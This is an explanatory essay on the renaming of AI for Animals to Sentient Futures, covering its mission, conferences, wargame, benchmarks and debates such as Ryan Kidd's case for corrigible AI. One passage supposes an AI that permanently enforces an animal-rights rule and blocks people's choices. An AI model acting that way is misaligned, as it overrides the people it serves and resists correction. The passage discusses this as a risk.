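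The first reason given for the change was that "Sentient Futures" would better reflect the goal of making the future go well for all sentient beings. The old name, "AI for Animals", left out machines that might be sentient.

The second reason was to avoid committing the organisation to "a specific theory of change", meaning one account of how its work would achieve its goals. Li did not say how the old name did this, but she may have meant that "AI for Animals" sounds like a plan to use AI as a tool, for instance to monitor livestock or decode animal calls. In 2026 she wrote that the organisation had known "for a while" that it was not especially suited to working on such tools directly. If she already thought so in July 2025, the old name would have suggested work that she preferred to leave to others.

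West and Lizka's memo makes a fuller argument for keeping options open, though Li did not cite it as a reason for the name. Anima International had asked them how AI that transforms society should affect animal advocacy, and they spent about three days on the question. They expected such a world to be so strange that most of today's victories would not carry over. For example, McDonald's promise to buy cage-free eggs may mean little if robots run the company or if nobody farms hens. They suggested giving much less weight to any work that would take more than ten years to produce results. Flexible capacity was one of the few things they thought might be useful both before and after AI transforms society.

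In the same comment, Li called capacity building "a fairly good bet" because a well-connected movement could quickly test promising ideas. But West and Lizka had struggled to find promising projects and did not recommend putting substantial money into the field yet. Lewis Bollard of Open Philanthropy also questioned their premise. He could imagine radical change in which people still wanted cheap, familiar food and McDonald's kept its policy, and he thought such futures were too likely to ignore.

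### The mission before and after

The organisation changed its description of its work before it changed its name. It published one mission statement in a forum profile from about February 2025 and another in Li's retrospective on the Berkeley conference in April. A third, from 31 October, opens *AI, Animals & Digital Minds NYC 2025* (Woodward, Li and carolinaollive, 2025), a report on a conference in New York.

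| | What the organisation sets out to do | Who should benefit |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025, AI for Animals | "steer AI and other technological developments" | "animals" |
| April 2025, Li | "build a multidisciplinary field around using technology—especially AI" | "nonhumans now and in the future" |
| October 2025, Woodward and colleagues | "scale up the size and influence of the community" working on AI and other transformative technologies | "sentient nonhumans" |

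AI for Animals was using "nonhumans" in place of "animals" by April, at least three months before it changed its name. Its *About us* page still carried the old name but already gave the aim as reducing suffering "for all sentient beings". This supports Li's first reason, since the new name matched a goal the organisation had already stated.

Sentient Futures has not settled whether that goal includes people. The October statement covers only nonhumans, but the later forum profile refers to "the welfare of all sentient beings", which would include humans.

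The first column changed too. In February the organisation aimed to steer technology by building a field. By October its mission was to enlarge the community of people who would do the steering. That fits the second reason, because members of a community can pursue different theories of change, but it also makes success easier to claim, since a community can double in size without any animal's life improving.

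### Digital minds and Ryan Kidd's reservations

Digital minds had been part of the work since at least June 2024, when they appeared in the title of the first London conference. AI for Animals launched its newsletter later that month, focusing mainly on biological animals but promising resources on digital minds because people might well create them and the ethical stakes would be enormous.

Ryan Kidd gave $1,500 through Manifund to cover the conference's sessions on digital minds. He estimated that these made up a quarter of the sessions, so he took a quarter of the $5,500 cost ($1,375) and rounded up. He thought that humanity might soon create intelligent artificial beings that deserved moral consideration, and that few philosophers were studying the matter. He did not object to the sessions on animal welfare or communication between species, but expected other donors to pay for them.

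Kidd did object to one of the movement's central aims, aligning early transformative AI with the interests of nonhumans. He expected the period in which such systems emerge to be dangerous, partly because society might lock in bad values. He wanted developers to focus first on making AI corrigible, meaning that it would accept correction from robust democratic institutions. People could work out what was best for nonhumans afterwards, in a "long reflection". He thought that including nonhuman interests from the start would complicate an already difficult problem.

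Li thanked Kidd and did not dispute his argument. She replied that she knew something about the trade-off between constraining an AI's values and preserving its ability to reason, but the terms "corrigibility" and "long reflection" were new to her. Kidd's concern, however, was about control rather than reasoning ability. Li said that "Animal-friendly AI = Misaligned AI", a talk the philosopher Bob Fischer gave in London, had introduced the idea well to people working on AI and animals. She also shared Kidd's comments with the AI Coalition and thought they had helped its members find a common language with AI safety researchers.

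Kidd's objection applies to artificial minds as much as to animals, so the broader name does not answer it. His proposal is difficult to follow, however, because developers cannot leave every question about animals until later. When someone asks a chatbot for a veal recipe, its developer has already influenced whether it provides one, adds a comment or refuses. Kidd could accept this and still insist that people must be able to reverse the developer's choice.

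West and Lizka had a related worry that animal-friendly values in AI, though probably good, were less obviously so than one might expect. West gave the example of a declaration that grants all beings a right not to have their genetic structure disrupted. It sounds kind to animals, but an AI that enforced it permanently might stop people from modifying farmed animals to feel less pain. West and Lizka therefore preferred teaching AI general values to teaching it rules about particular animals, such as hens.

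### Should animals and digital minds share an organisation?

Li told Kidd that she had tried to get Robert Long, one of the AI sentience researchers Kidd wished she had supported, to speak in London. She had not succeeded, but she had since been talking with Long about whether it made sense to discuss animals and digital minds together. She did not say what either of them had concluded.

*The state of the AIxAnimals field* (2026), by an animal welfare fundraiser who belongs to none of the organisations concerned, argues for combining work on animals with work on machine sentience. It treats the two as essentially one problem, deciding whose interests count morally. An AI system that disregards animals, which are known to be sentient, is unlikely to respect sentience in a machine. Researchers can also already measure how an AI system treats animals.

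West and Lizka, by contrast, thought it probably made sense for now to develop the two fields at least somewhat separately, though they expected the line between organic and artificial beings to blur. Speakers at the 2025 London conference raised difficulties that apply to machines but not to animals. Adrià Moret warned that training methods that make AI safer for people could harm the AI itself, if it has welfare. David Pearce doubted that digital sentience was likely in the near term.

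Sentient Futures has covered animals and digital minds at the same events, but often on different days. In New York in October 2025, the first day's short talks were about animals and the second day's were about digital minds. It also separated the subjects in May 2026, when participants in its project incubator presented their work. *Project Incubator Showcase, Day 2* (2026) lists 20 projects on AI and animals, with digital minds and other future questions covered the day before.

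Outsiders may still see Sentient Futures mainly as an animal organisation. Foresight Institute's 2026 podcast page *Constance Li on How AI could impact trillions of animals* describes it as working to make sure that new technologies improve animals' lives. The description does not mention digital minds.

### "Less breadth and more depth"

Two days before Li announced the broader name, she and her fellow organisers wrote that the movement needed "less breadth and more depth". In their retrospective on the London conference of 30 May to 1 June 2025, they argued that exchanging ideas and contacts across fields had produced much of the movement's early growth, but that more specialisation and action would now be most valuable.

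The organisers had just run a broad programme, with sessions on animal testing, diseases that spread from animals to people, software for exchanging whistles with dolphins, and reproductive rights for digital minds. About 115 people came to University College London for the first day, and up to 60 joined the weekend unconference. The organisers said the events had brought together almost 900 people, but this included more than 750 livestream views, and the same person can view a stream more than once.

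Of the respondents who attended both parts and expressed a preference, 25 preferred the unconference and four the conference. Only about 15% of respondents reported a major change in their thinking. The organisers wanted more time for individual meetings, more people with expertise in AI, and working groups that would continue afterwards.

The call for depth is compatible with the new name, because the organisers were advising a movement and the name describes one organisation within it. A broad organisation can bring specialists together, much as a university does. The call for depth is harder to reconcile with Li's second reason, because specialists have to commit to a theory of change, and an organisation with few staff and little money has to choose which specialists to support. The organisers did not say which subjects should get less attention.

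### The work since the renaming

The wargame Li had mentioned in her July comment took place in Warsaw in September 2025. Sentient Futures ran it to test whether the animal movement's existing theories of change would hold up as AI advanced. Nineteen movement leaders played governments, AI companies, meat producers, advocates, funders and the media over four rounds and three hours. The scenario began in January 2029, with China exporting an AI-run system for farming caged chickens. After the second round, American companies developed artificial general intelligence (AGI).

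Most of the advocates' usual methods failed. The American government banned cultivated meat, which is grown from animal cells, in the first round. Campaigns in Africa against the Chinese system had little effect because the chicken was cheap and plentiful. Vegan employees at an AI company held a successful strike over the use of its technology in animal farming, but once AGI could replace them, the government ordered the company to fire them. As war approached, governments put food security ahead of animal welfare.

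Every run of the game ended with the United States and China close to war. This is weak evidence about the future, since all the runs were versions of one exercise, which the organisers had adapted from a game about the AI race. Sentient Futures called its own starting forecast amateur and said it would have players focus more on animals next time. Still, the exercise was reasonable for an organisation that had not committed to a position, and it led to specific advice, such as building relationships with AI companies and preparing for large donations from their staff.

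The benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI models, rest on a more specific theory that some developers will improve how their models treat animals if they can measure it. AnimalHarmBench predates the new name. In November 2025 Sentient Futures introduced a second test, Animal Norms in Moral Assessment (ANIMA), which evaluates how language models reason about animal welfare. *The state of the AIxAnimals field* quotes a funder's April 2026 assessment that no leading AI company had adopted any of the few existing animal harm benchmarks.

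Much of the other work has been teaching and bringing people together:

- The New York conference had more than 90 attendees and cost about $20,100. A larger one followed in San Francisco in February 2026, for which Woodward (2025), in *Sentient Futures Summit Bay Area 2026*, had expected 200 to 300 people. Li and Zoe L (2026), in *Sentient Futures Summit Bay Area 2027*, announced the next for 12 to 14 March 2027.
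- *Want to make the future go well for animals* advertised an eight-week course on AI and animals and a seven-week course on neglected animals. Li said that the AI course took about 100 of 300 applicants in its first autumn and about 200 of 300 the next spring.
- The project incubator pairs newcomers with experienced mentors. Its first run, in spring 2026, had 34 mentors, 93 participants and 52 projects, according to Sentient Futures' *Funding compute/API costs for Incubator projects that build nonhuman welfare consideration*. For the autumn it planned 75 to 100 projects.
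- A residency in San Francisco hosts researchers and builders. One group of residents has been writing training material meant to help AI models reason well about animals.

Two of the incubator's benchmarks are now in Inspect Evals, a collection of tests from the UK AI Security Institute. One checks whether an AI travel agent avoids booking activities such as bullfights. Being in the collection makes a test easier for developers to find and run, but they still have to act on the results. The residents' training material is less certain to have an effect. On Manifund's *Animal welfare midtraining data creation*, a grantmaker who supported it warned that later training might remove its effects, and that it was unlikely to change models much at its present scale.

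In its funding request for the incubator, Sentient Futures also made a new argument, that work on nonhuman welfare could reduce the danger AI poses to people. It reasoned that an AI that learns to disregard beings because of their species, or because they are made of silicon, might come to treat moral consideration in general as conditional. This is nearly the opposite of Kidd's view that nonhuman interests would make it harder to keep AI under control. The underlying claim is that AI safety work focused only on humans also endangers humans. But Sentient Futures listed this as an assumption, and the projects it cited do not yet establish it.

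The range of this work fits Li's wish to avoid a single theory of change. She does have one for the organisation itself, which is that people with better contacts, knowledge and resources will find and carry out useful interventions, but she has left open which ones.

### A reader asks what the organisation does

In spring 2026 a forum user named Siobhan, who had worked for animal advocacy organisations for several years, challenged the whole approach in *AI and animal welfare* (2026). She argued that AI reflects what people want, including cheap meat, and that any concern for animals added to it would give way as soon as it threatened profits. She asked for a concrete example, in plain English, of what a company was planning, what advocates could do about it, and how many animals would suffer less as a result. She thought that using AI to develop cultivated meat was a clearer way to help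 animals.

Li replied that Siobhan was probably confused because Sentient Futures had communicated poorly. Cultivated meat, she wrote, needed expertise and money that her field lacked, and other people were already working on it. She thought that influencing AI developers was more practical, because their staff cared more about animals than most people did and many would accept changes that required little sacrifice. Her best example was the animal welfare wording in the European code of practice. The small group behind it, mostly volunteers, had met almost no opposition. She added that getting it enforced would take far more work than they could manage.

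Siobhan was only partly satisfied. She quoted the organisation's stated purpose from its homepage, finding ways of "weaving welfare into the core of future systems", and told Li that a casual reader could not tell from this what work it was doing.

Li answered that the organisation served people who were already interested and convinced, and that convincing the public, or even other effective altruists and animal advocates, was not its main strategy. She had deliberately made its Slack hard to join, and only 4% of the 9,388 messages members sent in the previous month were in public channels. Because the organisation had more applicants than it could handle, she preferred to strengthen the existing community before inviting more people. She also said that ideas in the field were changing so quickly that any official account of the organisation's reasoning would soon be out of date, which was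 a large part of why the website sounded so generic.

That is a fair reason not to publish a detailed strategy, but it does not explain why the description of the work was vague. A course or a conference is easy to describe even while the thinking behind it changes. *The state of the AIxAnimals field*, whose author admired what Li had built, also found that people were confused because the field had started with community building instead of concrete projects. By 22 June 2026, the EA Forum had a plainer description of Sentient Futures that listed its course, incubator, residency, conferences, Slack and newsletter.

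Siobhan had also asked whether there were other successes like the European code. Li said there was "nothing as concrete", and mentioned a possible effort to include animals in safety rules for self-driving cars. Siobhan still could not see how such preparatory work fitted the claim that the problem was urgent, or when animals would begin to benefit.
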